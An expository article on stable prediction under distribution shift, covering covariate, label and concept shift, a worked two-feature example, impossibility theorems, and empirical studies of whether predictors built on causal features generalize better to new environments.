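# Stable prediction under distribution shift: building predictors that hold in unknown environments

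## The problem: predicting where the model was not trained

A predictive model estimates an outcome from the features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood values. It learns to do this from past cases with recorded features and outcomes. The usual guarantees for such models assume that future cases come from the same source as the past ones. This assumption often fails, for example when a hospital buys a model that another hospital trained, or a bank keeps using last decade's model through a recession. Stable prediction is the branch of statistics and machine learning that aims to build models for places and times that the builder cannot sample in advance.

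The slides of a 2019 tutorial at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, illustrate the problem with cancer survival in two hospitals. Patients with higher incomes survive more often at the first hospital, while survival has little to do with income at the second. A model trained on the first hospital's records will predict better survival for patients with higher incomes, which works well there. It will still rank patients by income at the second hospital, where income barely predicts survival.

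That case is a teaching illustration, but similar failures have been measured in hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well neural networks trained at one institution performed at another. According to the review *Deep learning and artificial intelligence in radiology*, the networks performed strongly on new images from the hospitals where they had trained, but not on images from outside. Memorization of the training cases doesn't explain this failure, because the networks did well on new cases from the same hospitals.

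The ICML slides trace correlations to three sources, all of which can occur in the income example. Income may affect survival, for instance by paying for better drugs (causation). A third factor, such as general health, may raise both income and survival (confounding). The way patients enter the records may also create a correlation (sample selection). If a hospital admits poor patients only when they are very ill, its records will show a link between income and survival that doesn't exist in the surrounding town. The slides call the first source stable and the other two spurious. This doesn't always hold, because a causal effect can also differ in size from place to place. Income may matter less at the second hospital, for example, if drugs are free there. But the distinction explains why so much of the field borrows from causal inference.

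### Environments, features and ordinary training

*Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Cui and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment as a joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y. This distribution describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs, for example at one hospital, in one country, in one year or through one camera. An environment can also be a group of people. In one test, Kuang and colleagues split WeChat users by age, trained on those in their twenties and predicted for older ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use.

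Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools the training data and picks the function f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n training cases. A relation that will last and a relation that will vanish next year count alike in this sum, provided that they help equally on the cases at hand. A correlation that helps in training and can weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere is a spurious correlation.

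Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the condition that most of the field uses to define which features are safe to rely on. There is a set S of features such that the distribution of Y given S is the same in every environment under consideration. The features in such a set are called stable, and the sameness is called invariance. A feature is unstable if its relation to Y changes between environments. Kuang and colleagues give a cat's ears, nose and whiskers as examples of features that stay the same wherever the picture is taken.

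Their own assumption is stronger than Bühlmann's, and the difference matters for nearly everything later. Writing V for the remaining features, which they call noisy, they require that for all environments

P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S) = the same function everywhere.

The second equality is invariance. The first adds that V carries no further information about Y once S is known. If both hold, then all the shift between environments is in the joint distribution of S and V, as *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (2020) proves, and the best prediction from all the features is the same in every environment. A learner with unlimited data and a flexible enough model could then use ERM safely. Problems arise when the data or the model is limited. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which an analyst fits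 a straight line to a curved relation. An unstable feature happens to correlate with the curvature the line misses, so the fitted model gives that feature a weight that suits only the training environment.

The problem is harder without the first equality. V may then hold real information about Y that changes from one environment to the next, and ERM will use that information no matter how much training data it gets from a single environment.

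### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of X and Y factors as either P(X)·P(Y | X) or P(Y)·P(X | Y), and the standard name for a shift depends on which factor changes. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), different communities used different names until Moreno-Torres and colleagues standardized them in 2012.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
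|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Distribution of X | Y given X | The new hospital has older patients, but patients of equal age and condition fare equally well |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | Distribution of Y | X given Y | An epidemic makes the disease more common; its signs are as before |
| Concept shift | Y given X | In the pure case, the distribution of X | Patients with the same recorded features survive at different rates |

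*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds a fourth, sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups whose shares change while each group's joint distribution stays the same.

Covariate shift is the most studied of these. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them, and calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the features cause the label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because nothing can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between features and labels. If every label flips in the new environment, for example, the best model from the old environment is the worst possible model in the new one. Any useful method must therefore assume that some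 part of that relation stays the same.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in which P(X) and P(Y | X) change together were rare and perhaps impossible to handle. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* disputes that they are rare. This is plausible, because such a shift can occur whenever a transformation moves all the data in one direction, as when a recalibrated instrument adds a constant to every reading.

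Which kind of shift dominates depends on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that shifts in X prevail in computer vision, where people label the same picture consistently. In tabular data, shifts in Y given X prevail because of missing variables or hidden confounders. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on which columns a table includes. Suppose survival depends on smoking, and two hospitals differ in how many of their patients smoke. The difference between the hospitals appears as covariate shift if the table has a column for smoking, and as concept shift if it doesn't. The mixture of shifts in a dataset also can't be measured with certainty. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) treats a model's loss of accuracy in a new environment as the combined result of all three kinds, and offers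 only approximate measures of each because exact ones would require the true distributions.

### With and without data from the new environment

Two research programmes address distribution shift, and they differ in what data the model's builder has. In domain adaptation ("domain" is another word for environment), the builder has some data from the target environment, though perhaps only the features and not the outcomes, and can adjust the training data to resemble the target. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do well in practice but object that they need the test data beforehand. In domain generalization, the builder has data from one or more training environments but none from the target.

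Bühlmann describes the second situation using a set of observed environments, for example ten countries that supplied data, and a much larger set that contains it, for example all the countries in the world. The task is to use data from the small set to predict well throughout the larger one, which he defines as minimizing the largest expected squared error over the larger set. The 2018 version of stable prediction allows only one training environment but sets the looser goal of low average error and low variation of error, rather than a bound on the worst case.

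### A two-feature example

A small case with exact numbers will serve to compare methods throughout. Let S, ε and η be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let

Y = S + ε
V = aY + η.

The model must predict Y from S and V. The number a equals 1 in training but changes between environments. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, S a risk score from before admission, and V the amount of follow-up that doctors order once they see how ill the patient is. The value of a then varies between hospitals because their habits differ. S is called a causal feature because it influences Y, and V is called anti-causal because Y influences it.

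Consider any linear prediction bS + cV. Substituting for Y and V, the error is

Y − bS − cV = (1 − b − ca)S + (1 − ca)ε − cη,

and since the three variables are independent with variance 1, the mean squared error is

(1 − b − ca)² + (1 − ca)² + c².

When a = 1, setting b = 1 − c makes the first term zero. The remaining error, (1 − c)² + c², is smallest at c = 0.5, so ERM with enough data fits 0.5S + 0.5V, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Using S alone (b = 1, c = 0) doubles the error to 1. Every check possible at the training hospital, including a test on a fresh sample, therefore supports including V in the model.

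As a varies, the error of the ERM fit is 0.5a² − 1.5a + 1.5. This equals 1.5 at a = 0, where V is pure noise, and 3.5 at a = −1, where doctors order the most follow-up for the mildest cases. The best weights at a = −1 would be 0.5 on S and −0.5 on V, so the ERM fit has the wrong sign on V. Predicting with S alone gives an error of 1 in every environment, because the error does not depend on a when c = 0.

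S is stable in Bühlmann's sense: given S, Y is normal with mean S and variance 1 for every a. The stronger assumption of Kuang and colleagues fails because, when a = 1, V adds information about Y beyond S. The fit 0.5S + 0.5V is the true expected value of Y given both features in the training environment, so neither more data nor a more flexible model would change it. As a varies, the distribution of Y does not change, but the distribution of (S, V) and the relation of Y to (S, V) both do, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought rare. Kuang and colleagues also violated their own assumption in their synthetic experiments, where they created environments by keeping a sample with probability r if its noisy features matched the outcome and 1 − r otherwise. They acknowledged this and said it made the test harder.

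The ERM fit, which uses V, has a lower error than S alone for every a between about 0.38 and 2.62. At a = 1.5, its error falls to 0.375, below its training error. The argument against using V therefore depends on how far a can move.

### Average error and stability error

To score a model over several environments, Kuang and colleagues use two numbers. With k test environments and Errorₑ for the model's error in environment e,

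Average_Error = (1/k) Σₑ Errorₑ

Stability_Error = √[ (1/(k − 1)) Σₑ (Errorₑ − Average_Error)² ].

The second is the sample standard deviation of the errors. Their stable prediction problem is then to learn, from one training environment, a model for which both numbers are small across environments unknown at training time. Over the three environments of the example, with mean squared error as the error:

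| Prediction | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | Average_Error | Stability_Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.5S + 0.5V | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.83 | 1.53 |
| S alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows that low variation in error does not by itself show that a model predicts well. A model that ignores its input and always predicts 0 has an error equal to the variance of Y, which is 2 in every environment, so it has a perfect Stability_Error.

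A criterion that combines the two numbers can still favor a model that has learned nothing over the ERM fit. For tuning, Kuang and colleagues minimize Average_Error + 5 × Stability_Error, using root mean squared error as the error. Over these environments, the ERM fit scores 4.18 and the constant 0 scores only 1.41. The predictor that uses S alone scores best, at 1, but a search that never tried it could settle on a useless model such as the constant. Stability_Error also rises when the model does better than usual in an environment, just as it does when the model does worse.

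Average_Error and Stability_Error both depend on which environments are listed. If the environments are a = 0.8, 1, 1.2 instead of a = 1, 0, −1, the ERM fit has an Average_Error of 0.51 and a Stability_Error of 0.10. Few people would then choose the predictor that uses S alone, which has an error of 1 in every environment.

### How the problem took shape

The idea that causal relations stay the same when other things change is older than machine learning. Bühlmann traces it to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognized in 1943 that a model built on the causes of an outcome is invariant. Economists called the property autonomy or modularity, and *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) follows it into computer science, where it became the stable link between parent and child in a causal graph. Economists also found its limits. Robert Lucas argued in 1976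 that people adapt to a new policy, so a relation that held through earlier changes may not hold under that policy. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) makes the general point that invariance is always relative to a particular set of changes.

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed correcting for covariate shift by weighting each training case by the ratio of its density in the test data to its density in the training data, so that cases relatively more common in the test data count for more. This requires knowledge of the test distribution. Domain generalization, which Muandet and colleagues took up in 2013, does not require this knowledge and instead uses several training datasets. In 2016 Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reversed Haavelmo's reasoning from causes to invariance by searching data from several environments for invariance in order to find causes. Bühlmann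 suggests that nobody had tried this earlier because detecting invariance requires large and varied data.

Kuang and colleagues objected that these methods depend on the diversity of the training datasets, cannot deal with shifts that those datasets do not contain, and in most cases can require computation that grows exponentially with the number of features. In 2018 they therefore posed the problem with a single training environment and approached it by reweighting the sample. This approach relies more heavily on assumptions, since data from a = 1 alone cannot show that V is the feature to distrust. A year later, *Causal Inference and Stable Learning* presented the approach to a wider audience at ICML under the name "stable learning". In 2022 Cui and Athey, who had both worked on the 2018 paper, used the same name when they argued that causal ideas can improve prediction, in addition to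 their older use in deciding what to do.

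## Stating which changes the predictor must survive

Whether to use V depends on how far a can move, which can't be learned from data where a = 1. Suppose an analyst has a million records from the training hospital and doesn't know whether the model will be used at a hospital with a = 1 or one with a = −1. The records are the same in both cases, so a training method will return the same predictor. But the best predictor is 0.5S + 0.5V if a = 1 and 0.5S − 0.5V if a = −1, so no method can return the best one in both cases.

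The two-feature example also shows how much any linear predictor must give up. Adding the mean squared errors of bS + cV at a = 1 and a = −1 gives

2 + 2(1 − b)² + 6c².

This sum is never below 2, so every linear predictor has an error of at least 1 at one of the two hospitals. S alone is the only predictor that keeps both errors down to 1.

Features from the new hospital, without outcomes, are not enough alone to identify the best predictor there. The covariance of S and V equals a, so it would be −1 in the new records instead of 1. If the analyst knows that V = aY + η holds everywhere, they can infer that a = −1. But the same records could arise if Y still depended on S and V as it did in training and only the joint distribution of S and V had changed. In that case, 0.5S + 0.5V would still be the best predictor. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst needs either outcomes from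 the new hospital or knowledge of how V is generated.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind. Their learner has cases with labels (0 or 1) from the training environment and cases without labels from the target environment. It is judged against the best classifier in some known class, such as all rules that put a single threshold on one feature. They studied three assumptions:

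- Covariate shift: only the distribution of X changes.
- Similar features: the two feature distributions give nearly the same probability to any region where two classifiers in the class disagree.
- A shared good classifier: some classifier in the class has low error in both environments.

Earlier work had shown that the last two assumptions together are enough, even for ERM. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. For any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions in the pair but gives the method at least an even chance of misclassifying half or more of the target cases. Researchers invoke covariate shift most often, but in this setting it can't replace either of the other assumptions, and it isn't needed when both hold.

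Suppose, for example, that points are evenly spaced on a line. The training cases are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target cases are the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. A single rule labels every point, so covariate shift holds. The points can also be so close together that the two feature distributions are nearly indistinguishable to a threshold classifier. But every training label is 0, so a learner has no basis for predicting 1, and the best threshold for the training cases gets nearly every target case wrong.

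Ben-David and colleagues also examined the common remedy of weighting the training cases so that their features resemble the target's. They built two tasks that give the learner identical data. Weighting lowers the target error from 1 to 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to 1 in the other.

These are worst cases. Few medical relations alternate between neighbouring values, and according to the paper, domain adaptation clearly works in practice. An analyst can rule out the construction by assuming that the relation is smooth, but that is another assumption about how training and use are connected, the kind the theorems show is necessary. The theorems also cover domain generalization, since a method with no target data is equivalent to one that receives the target features and ignores them.

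Even when the analyst is right about what is stable, a predictor can still fail on feature values that never occur in training. Suppose the training hospital admits no patients with S above 1. The data then fit Y = S + ε, but they fit equally well a relation that goes flat above 1, and either relation could hold in every hospital. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, therefore assume that the training environments together cover every value of the causal factors. They cite results that generalization is impossible without such coverage even in a simple linear setting, and that neural networks extrapolate poorly for many nonlinear functions. Coverage can also require a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible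 feature values grows, although most of that sample can be unlabelled cases from the target.

### Four assumptions and the evidence for them

The strongest usual assumption is that the distribution of Y given all the features is stable across environments. Labelled data from two environments can refute it. The analyst fits the outcome separately in each environment and compares the fits at feature values that occur in both. In the two-feature example, a few hundred patients from each hospital would be enough to show that the weight on V changes sign. Support for the assumption comes mainly from knowing how the outcomes arise, for example knowing that people labelled photographs from the picture alone.

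Bühlmann's weaker condition requires stability given some subset of the features, or given some representation computed from them. We can check for this stability by comparing several labelled environments. The slope of Y on S is 1 in both a = 1 and a = −1, while the slope of Y on V is 2/3 in one and −2/3 in the other. But agreement between environments is evidence only about the changes that occurred between them. If all the training hospitals order follow-up in the same way, both V and S pass the check. Vuong and colleagues similarly point out that, with only a few training environments, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee generalization.

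Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, weaken the condition further. They let Y depend on the observed features and a hidden variable, and assume that this dependence is stable while the distribution of the hidden variable changes. The training data then narrow the best prediction in the target to a set of candidates but don't determine it, and the method trains against the worst of these. The paper reports 76% accuracy on a colored-digit test, while ERM and five other established methods fell to around 10%. The test reverses the link between color and label by design, much as moving from a = 1 to a = −1 reverses a correlation. On two sets of ordinary images, where the assumption holds only approximately, the paper claims only competitive results. The assumption can't be tested directly with any data, because one of its variables is hidden.

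Other methods assume that the shift is bounded, for example that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A bound of this kind can give a guarantee without anything being exactly stable. According to a theorem in Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, with high probability a classifier trained on the source has a target error no greater than the sum of

- the lowest target error in its class,
- a term that shrinks as the sample grows,
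- twice the average change in the labelling function, and
- twice the total variation distance between the feature distributions (the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event).

If the labelling function changes by 0.05 on average and the distance is 0.1, the guarantee allows 0.3 of extra error, which is too loose for most uses. The evidence for a bound comes from past shifts. An analyst could estimate *a* at every hospital that has used the model so far, and a single estimate outside the stated range would refute the bound. But even if every estimate fell within the range, a later hospital could still be more extreme.

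Finally, an analyst may assume that the environments come from a common distribution, so that the next hospital is a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. The analyst can then estimate performance in new environments from environments held out of training. If ten held-out hospitals and a future one are all random draws, the chance that the future one has the largest error of the eleven is 1 in 11. How the hospitals entered the study matters most for this assumption. Ten research hospitals that volunteered are poor evidence about rural clinics, and it would count against the assumption if the predictor did worse at a run of new sites than at all the held-out ones. The sample size is the number of environments, so a million patients from three hospitals count as three draws.

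### Splitting a past loss of accuracy

A model's past failure is evidence about which of these assumptions is realistic. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide the loss of accuracy between changes in X and changes in Y given X. Their running example, a model that predicts employment from census data, was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland.

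Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss in each for cases with features x. The two can be compared only at feature values that occur in both places, so the method builds a shared distribution of features M with density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both densities are high. The increase in loss then splits exactly into three parts:

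- E_M[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from changed X. It is large if cases that were already hard in training have become more common. Reweighting the training data may help.
- E_M[R_Q − R_P], from changed Y given X. It is large if the same kind of person has a different chance of being employed in Maryland. The remedies are labelled data from Maryland or new features that account for the difference.
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_M[R_Q], from changed X again. It is large if the model does badly on people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia. The remedy is to collect data on those people.

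The analyst trains a classifier to predict from the features whether a case comes from P or Q. The cases that the classifier can't confidently assign to either distribution get the most weight in M. The method needs some outcomes from the target, but fewer than training a new model there would.

The two-feature example shows that the split is partly a convention. When the ERM fit, 0.5S + 0.5V, is moved from a = 1 to a = −1, its error rises from 0.5 to 3.5. Here R_P is 0.5 everywhere and R_Q is 0.5 + V², so changed Y given X accounts for the mean of V² under the shared distribution, which is about 1.7 of the total rise of 3. The other 1.3 counts as changed X, because large values of V are less common in the shared distribution than in the target. Averaging over the training distribution instead would assign the entire rise to changed Y given X, since V² has mean 3 at both hospitals. Cai and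 colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions are possible and report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice. A split is therefore informative at 90 to 10 but of little use at 55 to 45.

### What past shifts in tabular data looked like

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition on a large scale. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets on income, moving house, public health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents, mostly with shifts between US states or between cities. Across 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changes in Y given X accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for the share of pairs where these changes were the main cause.) Many of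 these pairs may lie close to an even split, where the attribution is least certain, but changes in Y given X were clearly the main cause overall.

An income model trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and a change in Y given X accounted for 89% of the loss. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as business and education, which suggested that language might matter. When Liu and colleagues added a census column for English proficiency, the loss fell to 2.1 points. The same column brought no significant gain in South Dakota. A missing column had probably made the relation between X and Y unstable, but which column was missing depended on the destination.

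The type of shift also affected how well an algorithm's accuracy on the source data predicted its accuracy on the target data. The team ran 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. When they created a pure covariate shift by changing the mix of ages within California, source accuracy explained most of the variation in target accuracy (R² of 0.84). It explained little when the shift was from California to Puerto Rico (R² of 0.19). The ranking of the algorithms also varied from one shift to another. These results date from 2023 and cover only past shifts in tabular economic and traffic data, so they don't establish what happens in other fields, such as medicine.

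### Hidden confounding as a source of shift

The English-proficiency case fits a more general explanation in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025), which attributes distribution shift to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables U that influence both the features X and the outcome Y. If only the distribution of U differs between environments, the distributions of X, of Y, of X given Y and of Y given X can all change. The relation of X and Y given U stays the same, but an analyst who can't observe U can't use it.

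In the paper's simulation, Y rises with X inside every environment, but the mean of U differs so much between environments that a regression on the pooled data shows Y falling with X. Three methods designed for distribution shift gave similar results. Giving the regression summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the positive relation, and adding a recorded variable informative about U improved the predictions further. The paper concludes that models should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

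The evidence from real data is weaker than the evidence from the simulation. The team took eight datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* and measured each kind of shift by mutual information, which is how much knowing the environment reduces uncertainty about the other variable. For changed Y given X, they report values between about 1.9 and 2.1 in seven of the eight datasets, against at most 0.31 for changed X. But the outcomes are all binary, and the mutual information between a binary outcome and anything else can't exceed 1 bit. The estimates must be wrong, so they can't show that changed Y given X dominates.

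Even correct estimates would not establish hidden confounding, because other mechanisms produce the same mixture of shifts. In the two-feature example, which has no hidden confounder, the distribution of the features and the relation of Y to them both change with a.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. The result that favors environment-specific relations combines two inequalities. When X influences Y, the first is that conditioning on Y does not lower the information the representation carries about the environment, and the second is that conditioning on the representation does not raise the information Y carries about the environment. By the chain rule for mutual information, the two changes are always equal, so both inequalities can hold only if both changes are zero. Reddy and colleagues also compared five methods on the real data. XGBoost, a tree-based form of ERM, averaged 77.0%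 accuracy in new environments, while the three methods designed for shift averaged between 63.1% and 72.3%. These averages come from five random settings per method, without tuning, which may have hurt the specialized methods more.

Hidden confounding is still a plausible source of many tabular shifts, and it can violate Bühlmann's condition. If unrecorded general health influenced both S and Y in the example, the slope of Y on S could differ between hospitals, which would make S unstable.

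### Which methods fit which situation

The available data and the assumption that the analyst is prepared to defend together narrow the choice of method.

| Situation | Methods that can apply | What the analyst must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | ERM, or reweighting the sample | Y given all the features is stable |
| Several environments, each case labelled with its own | Searching for a stable subset or representation | The training environments differ in the ways that later ones will |
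| Several environments, mixed without labels | Inferring the environments, then searching for what is stable | Something about how the environments differ, because the mixture alone doesn't reveal what is invariant |
| A known bound on the shift | Training for the worst case within the bound | The bound holds wherever the model goes |

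## Choosing the features: causes only, or everything available

Before training a model, the analyst must decide which features it may use. A common recommendation is to use only the causes of the outcome, which in the two-feature example means using S and leaving out V. A mathematical result supports this advice, but in the broadest test on real tabular data, following it gave no benefit in any of the 16 tasks.

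### When the causes alone are the best choice

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, credit the supporting result to Nicolai Meinshausen. It concerns interventions, in which something outside the system sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the variable's usual causes. Suppose that Y equals a function of its direct causes plus noise. Let Q range over every environment that interventions on variables other than Y could produce. The coefficients of the true causal equation then minimize the worst-case risk,

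sup over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))],

over all choices of the coefficients θ.

The two-feature example shows why. If an intervention sets S to s and V to v, then Y = s + ε, and the mean squared error of bS + cV is

((1 − b)s − cv)² + 1.

Unless b = 1 and c = 0, some choice of s and v makes this error arbitrarily large. Predicting with S alone keeps the error at 1.

The result depends on three conditions:

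- Y's own mechanism is the same everywhere. If S had half its usual effect at a new hospital, so that Y = 0.5S + ε, predicting with S would have an error of 1.25 there, while a refitted model could reach 1.
- The features include every direct cause of Y. Suppose an unrecorded cause U raises Y one for one and averages 0.5S in training. A regression then gives S a weight of 1.5, which is wrong wherever U and S are related differently.
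- The environments differ only through interventions on other variables. A hospital that admits only severe cases violates this condition, because selecting patients by Y changes the relation of Y to S even though no mechanism has changed.

The result also allows interventions of any size, and it gives only an upper bound on the error. Another predictor may do much better in a particular environment. Nastl and Hardt cite earlier work showing that this can happen when the interventions are mild.

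### How far V can shift before it does harm

In the two-feature example, the ERM fit beats S alone when a is between about 0.38 and 2.62. At these limits, (3 ± √5)/2, the ERM fit's error, 0.5a² − 1.5a + 1.5, equals 1, the error of S alone. V would therefore still be worth including if doctors at a new hospital responded to illness only 40% as strongly as in training.

Suppose instead that a varies randomly between hospitals, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The average error of the ERM fit is then 0.5 + 0.5σ², which beats S alone if σ is below 1. An analyst who knew σ could do even better by reducing the weight on V. Giving V the weight c = 1/(2 + 2σ²) and S the weight 1 − c produces an average error of

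(1 + 2σ²)/(2 + 2σ²),

which is below 1 for every σ. When σ = 1, the weights are 0.75 on S and 0.25 on V, and the average error is 0.75, against 1 for both the ERM fit and S alone. Dropping V entirely makes sense if the analyst is guarding against the worst case over a wide range of a, or if a averages zero.

The case for using V is also stronger when the causes are recorded inaccurately. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that noise in the recorded causes leads a model to put weight on non-causal features. Suppose the hospital records S with an added error of variance 1. The best weights in training become 0.2 on the recorded S and 0.6 on V. This predictor does better than the recorded S alone when a is between about 0.28 and 2.72, a slightly wider range than before.

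Text experiments in the same paper show that removing non-causal material can lower accuracy. When noise replaced the words that people had not marked as reasons for the label, accuracy fell by about 10% in the training domain but rose by 1.5% elsewhere. In another comparison, it fell by 6.2% in the training domain and by 2.3% to 5.5% outside it. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example that favors causal constraints more clearly. A non-causal model had lower error than the causal model on data like its training data, but higher error once the correlations among the features changed.

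### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the advice on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. They used published research and consulted a medical practitioner to sort each task's features by their relation to the outcome. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. The arguably causal set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them. Anti-causal features are those that the outcome almost certainly influences.

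In the diabetes task, the model predicts from survey answers whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. It is trained on white respondents and tested on respondents of other races. The causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal set adds features such as body mass index, diet, exercise and income. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, so body mass index is only arguably causal. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and past strokes.

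The table shows four of the tasks. The last column gives the approximate range of accuracies on Nastl and Hardt's plots, across all feature sets and a constant prediction.

| Task | New environment | All features | Causal | Arguably causal | Anti-causal | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Races other than white | 25 | 4 | 17 | 6 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 23 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 60–80% |
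| Unemployment | No high-school diploma | 26 | 11 | 21 | 3 | 95–96% |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 | None listed | 87–89% |

The choice of features could therefore change accuracy by many percentage points for income but by only about one for diabetes or unemployment.

For each feature set, the team trained tree ensembles such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness to shift. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them using only data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

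Using all features gave the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both inside and outside the training environments in all 16 tasks. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal features in every task. Accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with the causal features in 7 tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting death in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

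In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. Those comparisons show that a few features such as age and sex predict poorly, but they give little evidence about stability. The arguably causal set is a better test because it usually contains far more information. In 15 tasks, models using this set had a drop in accuracy under shift that was indistinguishable from that of models using all features, so removing the other features lost some accuracy without making the model more stable.

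Each task also has only one split between training and new environments. The error bars reflect the number of people in the test data, not how the result would vary with a different choice of new environment. The evidence across tasks comes from 16 splits, several of which use the same survey.

Mistakes in sorting the features probably don't explain the result. The team removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which uses records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly on the first attempt. All the better subsets lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That feature is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly, but its distribution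 differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones.

Anti-causal features also helped more than one might expect from the theory. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. On their own, they predicted no better than a constant within the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside. One likely reason they helped is that accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. High blood pressure alone may not raise the probability of diabetes above 50%, but it can for someone who is also obese.

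### Letting an algorithm find the causes

Nastl and Hardt also tried five methods that use several training environments to look for relations that stay the same, including invariant risk minimization (IRM) and risk extrapolation. None of them beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks with enough data for these methods. Their accuracy usually fell between that of models trained on the causal features and that of models trained on the arguably causal features. The methods may have found roughly the same features that the experts chose, or they may just have predicted weakly.

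Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer from data which variables cause which, usually found no causes. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, identified causes in 1 of 6 tasks. The PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent of each other given others, identified causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and a version that allows for hidden variables did so in 1 of 14. For diabetes, both PC and this version identified only high blood pressure, which is more plausibly an effect. In a preliminary run on a sample of 1,000 people, another algorithm identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

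These failures are partly due to the data tables, which mix categories with continuous measurements. Running the PC algorithm required sorting the continuous measurements into five bins. But analysts with similar tables would face the same difficulty.

### The reply from causal researchers

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks did not meet the conditions under which causal features should help. They looked at the three datasets where models using all features had the largest advantage (income, public health coverage and voting) and used Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome shifted. Many of the features labelled causal had the largest shifts, including race and place of birth in the income data, and age and difficulties with vision and cognition in the health-coverage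 data. Many non-causal features had hardly shifted, so a model with all features could rely on them safely.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were unrecorded confounders. A third explanation is possible if the plots show Y's relation to each feature separately, as they appear to. Y's relation to one cause can change because that cause's correlation with the others changes, even when the distribution of Y given all its causes stays the same. The shift measure is also hard to interpret, since Nastl and Hardt report values for whole tasks that range from 0.01 to over 47 billion. The plots are therefore better evidence for the stability of the non-causal features than for any particular explanation of why the causal ones shifted.

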